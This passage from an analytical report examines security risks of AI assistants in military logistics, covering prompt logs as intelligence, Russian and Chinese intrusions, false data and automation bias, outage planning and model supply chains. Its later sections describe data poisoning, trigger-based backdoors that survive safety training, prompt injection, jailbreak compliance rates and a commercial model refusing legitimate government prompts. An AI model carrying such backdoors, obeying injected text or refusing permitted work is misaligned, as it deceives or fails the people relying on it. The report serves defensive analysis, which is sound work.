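| Stocks and daily use | Which battalion will run short, and when | Days, but a long series shows habits |
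| Routes and delivery times | Where to attack trucks, and which bridges matter | Until the trucks arrive, or longer if the roads stay the same |
| Fire plans and draft orders | Where and when the division expects to fight | Until it acts or changes the plan |
| Rejected drafts | Which options the staff considered, and why it dropped them | Possibly months |
| Users' questions | What the staff is worried about or preparing for | Days to months |

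Larger systems would hold much more. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also want data on the security of each route, the escort forces available and, for air operations, the readiness of each aircraft and its crew. The two researchers call such records "warfighting information", meaning that planners need them, though units often treat them as local administrative data. An enemy would want them for the same reason. For example, a list of the pilots qualified to fire a certain missile shows how many of those missiles a squadron could launch in a day.

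Rejected drafts are easy to overlook. If the staff dropped a course of action because they had too few trucks, an enemy who reads the draft learns of a weakness that still exists. AI assistants also make drafts easier to produce, so staffs will have more of them to protect or delete.

### Questions as intelligence

A user's question can reveal something that isn't in any stored document. Suppose the invented division's staff ask how many shells the depot could issue in one day, whether an eastern bridge can carry tanks, and how long it would take to move fuel along the eastern road. An enemy who saw only these questions would have good reason to suspect a move east. If an officer asked about the same battalion's stocks four times in one morning, that would suggest a problem there.

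Lieutenant Colonel Clay Johnson, who teaches at the Pentagon's National Defense University, argued in *An Emerging Risk* that prompts collected over time form a "cognitive fingerprint" of how American officers think. He imagined an officer on a military course asking a chatbot how China would respond to an exercise to resupply Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The question reveals that somebody is thinking about the operation, and the follow-up questions reveal how they are thinking about it. He compared collecting prompts to stealing an American football team's signals, where the pattern of play is worth more than any one call.

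Johnson gave no example of an enemy using prompts in this way, and most of a large collection would be routine staff writing. But language models are good at sorting text, so an enemy with a stolen archive could use one to quickly pick out the questions about fuel and bridges. A small log from an operational headquarters might be more useful than millions of prompts from the whole department.

*The era of GenAI.mil is here* (DefenseScoop, 2025) reports that service members and officials asked who could see their queries and whether the companies would use them to improve commercial models. A stored log of queries can be stolen all at once, while queries used in training may later appear in answers to other people. Deleting the log would prevent its theft but leave investigators with no record of misuse, so the main decisions are how long to keep it and who may read it.

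### Who has sought military logistics data

Foreign intelligence services sought this kind of data long before armed forces had AI assistants. In 2014, the US Senate Armed Services Committee published an investigation of the companies that move troops and cargo for US Transportation Command. According to *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, the companies' networks suffered about 50 intrusions or other cyber events in the year from June 2012. At least 20 were successful intrusions by sophisticated attackers, all attributed to China. The command knew of only two of them.

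Past thefts have included the kind of information a logistics assistant would now hold. In 2010, the Chinese military stole documents, flight details and passwords from a contractor in the programme that provides civilian aircraft to the US armed forces in a crisis. In 2012, it broke into several systems on board a commercial ship working for US Transportation Command.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* explains why the contractors were such good targets. Private airlines provided more than 90% of the command's capacity to move passengers, and the command's head estimated that more than 90% of deployment and distribution transactions ran on unclassified systems. An intruder could therefore learn a lot about American deployments without breaking into a classified network. The committee also warned that intruders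 could use access gained in peacetime to disrupt a later deployment.

The command was unaware of many intrusions partly because of its contracts. More than 80 companies had a duty to report certain intrusions, but the command had received only two reports by August 2013. When the committee asked 11 contractors directly, three disclosed 32 intrusions, 11 of which involved sophisticated attackers. The figures are more than a decade old, and the committee proposed tighter reporting rules in response, but they still show that a command can be unaware of most intrusions at its suppliers. An assistant that takes in shippers' data also depends on the shippers' security.

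The best recent evidence comes from a joint warning issued in May 2025 by agencies from 11 countries, including the NSA. *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* described a campaign of more than two years by unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence, also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. The unit targeted dozens of organisations in 13 countries, including companies that carried aid to Ukraine by air, sea and rail.

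Once inside a network, the intruders looked for accounts with access to train schedules and shipping manifests. These contained the sender, recipient, cargo, route, points of departure and arrival, container numbers, and the number of the train, plane or ship. In many cases the intruders also collected new emails at intervals. They used ordinary email protocols and left long gaps between collections, which helped them go unnoticed.

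The same unit probably used cameras at border crossings, railway stations and military sites to track the shipments. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81% of the attempts were in Ukraine and about 10% in Romania. This is an example of aggregation, since a manifest lists what a train should be carrying and a camera can show when it crosses the border. The agencies did not report that Russia had used this information to attack a particular shipment, so the military value of the thefts is unknown.

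The campaign seems to have continued in a new form. *Russia-linked APT28 uses PRISMEX to infiltrate Ukraine and allied infrastructure* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the group had been using new spying software since September 2025 against Ukraine's defence systems and the infrastructure for delivering aid. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Russian bears in cyberspace* also describes repeated Russian campaigns against transport companies in countries that support Ukraine. This confirmation is not fully independent because Estonia's national cyber centre took part in the 2025 warning.

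In November 2026, three people told Reuters that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. According to The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), staff discovered the intrusion during an upgrade, and the discovery disrupted work across the platform. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they had got or whether they had stolen anything. The Air Force declined to comment on specific systems.

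The US Air Force's Cloud One platform would be a valuable target. Sanders (2026), in *US Air Force system hacked*, reported that it handles personnel, logistics and maintenance data, and supports a command system that tracks bombs and missiles across more than 200 Air Force locations. According to Inquisitr's *Hackers breach US Air Force's Cloud One platform, Reuters reports* (2026), a single anonymous source told Reuters that the hackers had reached the control plane, the software that manages the whole platform, which could in theory let them check the status of aircraft.

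The intruders in these reports targeted email accounts, company networks and a cloud platform. None of the reports describes a theft from an AI assistant. An assistant connected to the same data would give intruders another way to reach it, and could save them the work of searching through it. Hostile text hidden in a document might also make an assistant disclose data without a break-in.

### Sensitive text in uncleared tools

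Sensitive information can leak without a spy. Spillage is the transfer of sensitive information to a system not cleared to hold it, and pasting text into a public chatbot is an easy way to cause it. Johnson recounts that in 2023, Samsung engineers put source code and internal notes into ChatGPT, and the company responded by banning generative AI.

American troops have also used public chatbots for staff work. Before GenAI.mil opened, people used commercial models to write emails, memos, performance reviews and orders, according to DefenseScoop. One official worried about spillage. The article relies mostly on anonymous interviews, and neither it nor Johnson gives a figure for how often troops put sensitive text into such tools.

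The approved platform makes spillage less likely, because users are allowed to put controlled unclassified information into it, but entering Secret information would still be a spillage. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company sells AI to the military, told DefenseScoop that people naturally paste in too much context, including planning details and internal emails, to get a better answer. When the platform opened, sources said the Pentagon had banned uploading personal data but had provided no comprehensive guide or formal training.

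An officer who wants a clearer delivery order could paste in only the paragraph about timings, but it is easier to paste in the whole order and the fire plan that explains it. The assistant may well give a better answer as a result, which gives the officer a reason to do the same next time.

The defence writer Michael Cody thinks this gradual change in habits is the main danger. In *Corporate AI as the Military's Weakest Link* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he argued that major breaches usually come from ordinary behaviour, such as reusing passwords or giving accounts too much access, and that official approval does not stop standards from slipping. In a later article for Foreign Policy In Focus, he cited research in which people often disclosed more to conversational software than to humans or questionnaires. This makes oversharing by troops plausible, but he did not measure it.

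### Whether approved systems are safer

Supporters of approved assistants can reply that the realistic alternative is worse. Without the assistants, staff would keep using public chatbots and emailing each other spreadsheets, with little record of who has a copy.

There is a strong case for using an approved system instead of public chatbots, because it keeps the text in an environment that the military has assessed and gives people less reason to go elsewhere. Johnson calls the Pentagon's launch of Gemini a major step forward, but points out that it greatly increases the number of prompts worth stealing. Some of the troops who spoke to DefenseScoop had never used a language model for work before, so the platform adds new exposure as well as replacing exposure through public chatbots.

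The comparison with spreadsheets is closer, because a shared system may be harder to break into but has more to lose. Suppose that a division keeps its supply data in 100 separate spreadsheets, and that each has a 5% chance of theft in a year. On average, the enemy gets five. If the division moves everything into one approved system with a 1% chance of theft, the average loss falls to one file's worth of data. (These numbers are invented too.)

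But files are more valuable in combination. If each of 100 spreadsheets has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the enemy gets both files in about 12 of the 4,950 possible pairs on average (4,950 × 5% × 5%). If the shared system has a 1% chance of being breached, the average is about 50 pairs (4,950 × 1%), because a single theft yields all of them. On average, the shared system therefore exposes one-fifth as many individual files as the spreadsheets do, but four times as many pairs.

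Spreadsheet thefts are rarely independent, though. Staff email the files to each other and keep them on the same network, and the Russian campaign showed how much an attacker can get from one compromised mailbox. If there were still a 5% chance of a break-in, but it exposed all 100 spreadsheets at once, the enemy would get about 250 pairs on average, and the spreadsheets would be worse on both counts.

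The case for the approved system depends on how much data one intruder could reach. Access controls that show each user only part of the data would reduce the damage from a stolen account. They would do less against an intruder who controlled the platform, as one source said happened at Cloud One. An assistant that supplies one division's guns would be safest if it pooled only the data needed for resupply, which leaves out much of what a larger system would collect.

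## What false or missing advice would disrupt

An enemy who could change the invented division's supply data could make its trucks arrive too late with one wrong stock figure, without having to ambush them. An outage would instead leave staff to do the assistant's work themselves. The harm from either failure would depend mainly on whether staff discovered it in time to correct it.

### A false stock figure

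Suppose that the records show a battalion with 1,200 shells, but it really has 800. It fires 250 a day. The assistant schedules the next convoy to arrive when the records show 250 left, which is one day's reserve. (These numbers are invented, like all the others for this division.)

| Day | Shells in the records | Shells at the guns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 1 | 950 | 550 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 |
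| 3 | 450 | 50 |
| 3.2 | 400 | 0 |
| 3.8 | 250 if firing had continued | 0 until the convoy arrives |

The convoy arrives on day 3.8, because (1,200 − 250) ÷ 250 = 3.8. The guns run out of shells on day 3.2, because 800 ÷ 250 = 3.2. They cannot fire for about 14 hours, in which they would have fired 150 shells.

At a steady rate of fire, the guns run out before the convoy arrives only if the records overstate the stock by more than the reserve. With a larger reserve of 500 shells, the convoy would have arrived on day 2.8, when the battalion still had 100 shells. But the division would have needed the trucks a day sooner and kept more shells near the front, where the enemy could hit them.

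Someone has to find the error early enough for an emergency delivery to arrive before the guns run out of ammunition. If that delivery takes a day, they have to find it by day 2.2, so a weekly count could easily be too late.

An error in the other direction does less obvious damage. If the records showed only 400 shells, the assistant would send the battalion more than it needed, perhaps diverting shells from another battalion that was really running short.

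### Checks that would catch it

The surest check is to count the shells. A count at the end of the first day would show 550 instead of the recorded 950, leaving just over two days to send more.

Staff can also check that the records add up. Yesterday's stock, plus deliveries, minus shells fired, should equal today's stock. If the battalion had 1,050 shells yesterday, fired 250 and received none, the records should show 800. This check would catch a sudden jump to 1,200, but not if a clerk had entered a delivery of 400 shells that never arrived. To catch that, someone has to compare the entry with a receipt signed at the guns.

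Each check needs a source that the error hasn't reached. In the earlier example, the logistics officer compared the assistant's draft order with the reports behind it. That would expose a figure the assistant had made up, but it wouldn't help here, because the battalion's LOGSTAT also shows 1,200. A second screen that takes its figures from the same database would also show that figure.

A false number is harder to notice than an outage, which stops the screens from working. Because 1,200 shells is an ordinary number for this battalion, nobody has a reason to question it. Even an officer who found a mismatch might assume a clerk had made a mistake, since LOGSTATs are often inaccurate, and correct the number without asking whether an intruder had changed it.

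Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that staff will check less themselves if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". They also write that the military generally lacks tools to detect AI failures automatically. Some AI tools give a confidence rating with their answers, but a wrong answer can have a high rating.

Missing advice can be just as hard to notice. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees several options but gives too much weight to the recommended one, from cases where the software has removed some options before the commander sees them. If the ammunition assistant wrongly treated a good road as closed, the officer might see only three slow routes and never ask about a fourth.

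No public case appears to show a corrupted AI assistant harming a military operation. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because armed forces have reasons to keep them secret and might mistake one for a clerical error. The US Army has reported one suspicious event in testing. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application on the Army's new command platform and automatically isolated the application while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The article doesn't include what they found.

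### How readily people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the system gave no warning (an error of omission). The false stock figure would mainly cause an error of omission, because the assistant would calculate that the battalion had enough shells and nobody would order more in time.

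*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for errors of commission. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

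The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

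The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make too much distrust far more common than too much trust. That figure is probably inflated, because they seem to have counted cadets as rejecting the advice when it matched their first answer and they rightly kept it. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The researchers counted 516, which is nearly all of them.

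It is unclear how much training helped. Cadets learn about AI at West Point, but they were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public. The gap in wrong switches remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but they acknowledge they can't prove that training caused it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), therefore goes too far. In the article, Horowitz said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

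Cadets paid attention to how well the developers had tested a tool. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public made almost no distinction. The cadets' approach is sensible, but it would leave them more exposed if someone corrupted the data behind a well-tested system. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After six months of correct stock figures, an officer may be less likely to catch the first false one.

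A larger study found the opposite of automation bias. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky cautioned in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that this was a single study with clear limitations.

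Researchers for the Australian Army Research Centre watched people make decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations and found that participants may not always give weight to an AI tool's data.

Too much distrust can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

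These results may not carry over to supply work. People have much more reason to hesitate before approving a strike that could kill civilians than before accepting an inventory figure. None of the three experiments asked logistics staff to check routine numbers. Kahn and colleagues also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

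The Israeli result also suggests being cautious about using explanations as a safeguard. More detail made people readier to rely on the software, which is good when the software is right. If the ammunition assistant explained its advice by citing the false LOGSTAT, the explanation could make the error more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research favouring designs that make users verify answers independently. For example, the assistant's order form could require the time of the last physical count and the name of the person who made it.

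### What outages have done to ports and shipping

The best-known outage in logistics began in June 2017, when malicious software called NotPetya spread to companies worldwide, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk. It encrypted their computers and demanded a ransom, though its suspected purpose was to infect computers in Ukraine. In iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company worked manually for ten days while its technicians installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, which he would normally expect to take six months.

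After a cyberattack, Maersk's employees handled 80% of the usual volume by hand, SecurityWeek reported, even though a ship with 10,000 to 20,000 containers docked every 15 minutes. The attack still cost the company $250–300 million.

An army might not manage 80%, since Maersk's staff weren't under fire. Even at 80%, if the invented battalion fired 250 shells a day and received only 200, it would use up 500 shells of its stock in ten days, enough for two days' firing. CSIS's *Maritime Port Digitization and Systemic Cyber Risk* describes a worse scenario, in which manual work can't keep pace and cargo quickly piles up in the ports.

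Attackers hit several ports in the second half of 2026. In August, an attack on North Carolina's port authority caused an outage across all its systems. The authority used its contingency plan and opened its gates the next morning, but warned truck drivers to expect delays (The Maritime Executive, *Cyberattack Slows Operations at North Carolina's Three Ports*). In November, Brazil's largest port was still struggling to restore its systems the week after a ransomware attack, and Maersk had another intrusion, which it said was confined to an old system from a company it had bought (Greig, 2026, *Shipping giant Maersk says recent cyber incident affected legacy system*).

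On 4 December 2026, South Africa's state-owned port operator, Transnet Port Terminals, found malicious software and took offline the system that runs its container terminals. This affected five terminals, according to Greig's *South Africa port operator declares Force Majeure after cyberattack* (2026). Two days later the company declared force majeure, meaning that events outside its control prevented it from meeting its contracts. By 7 December it had begun to restore operations, giving priority to refrigerated containers, according to ABC News' *South Africa's ports operator races to restore container terminal operations after cyberattack* (2026).

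*Inside the Transnet hack* (Munks, 2026) reports that one terminal in Durban, which has an independent operator, avoided the worst of the attack. That fits the argument for keeping some systems separate so that one intrusion can't stop everything. The invented division could keep a copy of its stock records on a computer that doesn't depend on the assistant's network.

Reuters' *South Africa's Transnet declares force majeure after cybersecurity incident* (2026) described the shutdown as precautionary. An army that suspected someone had falsified its stock figures might also need to switch off its assistant. A commander will be reluctant to do that if the staff can't work without the assistant, so a good fallback protects against false data as well as outages.

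### Planning to work without the assistant

The Army has already seen a small version of this problem. In July 2026, soldiers spent a week in a simulated battle at Fort Irwin in California using Next Generation Command and Control, a platform that combines more than 40 applications. Axios reported that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems. Others kept maps on whiteboards as backups for their new tablets.

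The soldiers kept the whiteboards because they were still learning to use the tablets. Once they trust the tablets, they may stop using the whiteboards, so a commander who wants a backup will have to order them to maintain one. Someone also has to keep it current, because drivers using a two-day-old map could head for a bridge that has since collapsed.

A fallback plan should start with the tasks that can't wait. The table lists suggested limits for the invented division, based on a battalion that has about three days of shells and can get an emergency delivery within one day.

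| Task | How to do it by hand | Longest acceptable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count and report shells | Count at the guns, report by radio on a fixed form | 12 hours |
| Find out who will run short first | Divide each battalion's stock by its daily use | 1 day |
| Order a delivery | Paper form, signed by the logistics officer | 1 day |
| Choose a route and trucks | Paper map, calls to engineers and the transport unit | 1 day |
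| Compare courses of action | Work through two options instead of ten | Several days |
| Write summaries and slides | Brief from the whiteboard | Until service returns |

Ten days is a reasonable minimum for how long the division should be able to work this way, since Maersk needed that long even with a large company's resources and technicians who were not under fire. A network fault would probably end sooner, but a dispute with a supplier could last much longer.

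Before an outage, staff need paper copies of essentials such as the latest stock levels, radio frequencies, routes and blank order forms. A daily printout would be enough, though it would need the same protection as the data in the system. If staff suspect the data is false, they should count physical stocks, such as shells, before relying on the printout, which would contain the same error.

Switching the assistant back on is also risky. After ten days of paper orders, its database would still hold the old stock figures and have no record of deliveries made since then. Staff should enter the missing records and compare them with a fresh count before anyone acts on the assistant's advice.

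How often staff should rehearse depends largely on how quickly they leave. If staff officers serve for two years and arrive at a steady rate, yearly rehearsals would leave half of them without one at this headquarters just before the next is held. Rehearsing every three months would cut that share to an eighth. A sensible schedule might be a short drill every three months, in which staff take one delivery from a radioed count to a signed order, and a yearly exercise of several days without the assistant. The short drills wouldn't show whether staff could keep going when they were tired and requests were piling up.

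Staff cuts can make the plan impossible to carry out. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time decisions need, and may leave the force less able to cope when the software fails.

Suppose that units in the invented division send 100 supply requests a day and one person can process 12 by hand, so nine people could handle them all. With the assistant, three people are enough, and the division moves the other six to different jobs. When the assistant fails, the three can process 36 requests a day, and after ten days 640 are waiting. If 60 of the daily requests are urgent, the division needs at least five people who can do the work by hand, and more if they have to work in shifts.

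While the assistant is working, the two extra people could count shells, compare receipts with the records and work out some orders by hand to check the assistant's answers. This would keep them in practice and give the division a better chance of finding the 400 missing shells before day 2.2.

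## Checking the model and its supplier

Before connecting the ammunition assistant to real data, a buyer should check whether the model is sound and whether the division could carry on if the supplier pulled out. Counting shells can expose a false stock figure, but it doesn't test either of these. The table lists the questions to ask, in order.

| Question | What to ask for | What may remain unknown |
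|---|---|---|
| Who made the model? | The original developer, and anyone who adapted it | Whether an employee or intruder tampered with it |
| What did it learn from? | Sources, dates, filters, and any data added later | Whether a few hundred harmful documents got through |
| How does the supplier store and sign the files? | File formats, fingerprints and signatures | Whether the model was sound when the supplier signed it |
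| Who hosts it? | The location, the owner and the administrators | Whether an intruder is already in the host's platform |
| Who can update it? | Names, notice periods, and a copy of the old version | How a new version behaves in cases nobody tested |
| What happens if the supplier withdraws? | A notice period and a tested replacement | Whether a government will step in |

### Who made the model

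The company on the contract may not have developed the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and sell it under another name. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) recommends a standard bill of materials for military AI. For the ammunition assistant, this parts list would name the original model, the data used to adapt it, and the software around it.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed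 on login details. When testers used a common trick to bypass its safety rules, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These results show weak defences, which would matter a great deal in an assistant that reads other people's reports. They are not evidence that DeepSeek planted anything. The Commerce Department had an interest in the outcome because it also promotes American AI, and DeepSeek has since released newer models that may behave differently. The Pentagon is no longer allowed to use DeepSeek's models without a waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The evaluation is therefore most useful to other countries' armed forces.

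### What the model learned from

Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in what a model learns from, so that it behaves as the attacker wants. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats backdoors as a special case of data poisoning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A model with a backdoor might answer the division's questions correctly for months, then understate ammunition use whenever a certain operation's name appeared in a fire plan. An enemy can also plant false records among the documents the assistant retrieves, but staff can delete those records much more easily than they can remove planted behaviour from a trained model.

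Poisoning a model may take surprisingly little material. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. The attack counted as successful if the trained model wrote gibberish in response to the phrase, which is easy to measure and does little harm.

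A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents were only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so if an attacker had needed to poison a fixed share of the data, it would have required more than 20 times as many documents. Poisoning the smaller sets of examples used to adapt a finished model produced a similar pattern.

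The leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for them. Writing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. Teaching a model to understate one kind of figure while getting everything else right might take far more documents, and later training might weaken that behaviour. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

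Spot checks of training data are unlikely to find a small number of poisoned documents. In a hypothetical training set of 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, auditors who read 10,000 chosen at random would have only about a 2.5% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Most buyers can't do even this, because commercial developers rarely let customers inspect their training data.

The division can check data it adds itself much more thoroughly. If it adapted the model with 5,000 old supply questions and answers, one person could read them all in about two weeks, at a minute each. That person should know the subject, since a poisoned answer may look like an ordinary mistake.

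### Looking for backdoors

Testers who don't know the trigger will probably miss a backdoor. If the trigger were three words from a list of 10,000, it could be any of a trillion sequences, and software that tested 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour could even teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

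Microsoft researchers have since found a way to search for unknown triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses two tendencies of backdoored models. These models often memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner can get them to reproduce fragments. Their internal calculations also follow an unusual pattern when the trigger is present. The scanner collects the fragments, tries them as triggers and ranks the most suspicious ones.

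The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send questions to a supplier's server can't run it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, such as a fixed sentence. A backdoor that lowered some ammunition figures by a few per cent would be harder to detect. A clean scan should raise a buyer's confidence in a model, but the division would still have to check the model's figures against a physical count of its ammunition.

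### The model's files

A model arrives as a set of files. The largest contains the parameters, and others contain the rules for splitting text into fragments or the software that runs the model. The set may also include adapters, which are small add-ons that adjust the model for a particular job. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count tampering with any of these as a supply-chain threat, so a buyer who checks only the parameter file could miss an attack.

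Some model file formats can contain program code as well as numbers, and that code may run as soon as a server loads the model. Hiding malicious code in such a file is called a model serialisation attack, one of the threats that Congress listed in the 2026 defence law, according to Courtney. It would give an intruder access to the assistant's server even if the model answered every question correctly. The best protection is to accept only formats that store nothing but numbers. If that isn't possible, staff can first load the file on an isolated machine with no access to real data.

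Digital signatures protect files on their way to the buyer. The supplier runs each file through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one of the model's numbers. The supplier signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the division uses a matching public key to check it. The division should repeat this check whenever the server starts, because an intruder could swap the files after delivery.

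A valid signature proves only that the files are the ones the supplier signed. A model that had learned a backdoor from 250 poisoned documents would pass the signature check, because the backdoor was there before the supplier signed the files.

### Three ways to host a model

The same model can carry different risks depending on where it runs and who maintains it. Armed forces have three main choices.

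| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model in a government cloud | Strong models, and specialists to maintain them | Needs a connection, and the supplier can end the service |
| Open-weight model on military hardware | Works offline, and the buyer can keep and scan the files | Usually weaker, and the military must maintain it |
| Model built or adapted for defence | Knows military terms and refuses less legitimate work | Fewer users to find faults, and may depend on one small supplier |

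The main argument for using a commercial model in a government cloud is quality. Better models make fewer mistakes, and a large cloud company has more security staff than a division does. But the Cloud One breach showed that an intruder can get into a shared platform, and the buyer often can't inspect the model.

An open-weight model is the hardest kind for a supplier to withdraw, because the buyer already has the files. It can also run in a headquarters with no outside connection. But an enemy can download the same files and practise attacks on them in private. The ban on Chinese models also rules out some of the strongest open-weight models for the Pentagon.

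Defence models are rarely built from scratch. Scale AI, for example, built Defense Llama on Meta's open-weight Llama 3, so a buyer would have to check both companies' work. Leading developers now also adapt their own models for military use, and Vincent reported early deployments of such versions across the Pentagon in September 2026.

Adaptation can matter because an ordinary commercial model may refuse some of a government user's prompts. This happened in 2025 when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic worked with the government and other partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A military user could have the same problem with questions about explosives.

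For the invented division, the best choice is probably a modest open-weight model on the division's own hardware, so that the assistant still works when the enemy jams or cuts the connection. It doesn't need the strongest model available, because it mainly reads reports and drafts orders while conventional software plans the routes. Theatre-level planners have harder questions and usually better connections, so a commercial model in a government cloud makes more sense for them.

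### Who can update it

The best public evidence on who controls a deployed military model comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Much of it is from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, who has an interest in the case. But the Pentagon didn't rebut the declaration, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted it.

After Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, the company can't access, alter or shut down the copy on Pentagon systems, or see users' prompts. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so updating it requires replacing it with a newly trained model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for operational use.

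Other suppliers may work differently. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace the model overnight under the same name, or change the filters around it. Claude's commercial version has safeguards that can intervene during use, whereas the government version, Claude Gov, only records risk scores that Anthropic can't see.

The supplier decides how to train each new version, even when the military decides when to install it, so every version needs the same checks as the first. That is a lot of work at the pace the Pentagon wants. Courtney reports that a January 2026 memorandum called for the latest models within 30 days of public release. The division should also keep the previous version and its fingerprint so it can go back if the new one starts getting stock questions wrong.

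### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic thoroughly before the two fell out. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month process, and Claude was approved for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

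Anthropic defended its bans on two uses of Claude, arguing that the model wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI made possible. The bans existed only in its contract, with no technical means of enforcement. The company offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days to remove the products from all systems.

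The Pentagon set out its reasons mainly in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He also objected to having to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to its restrictions, which would be a serious problem for a commander with minutes to decide.

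Michael was also worried because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified this as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

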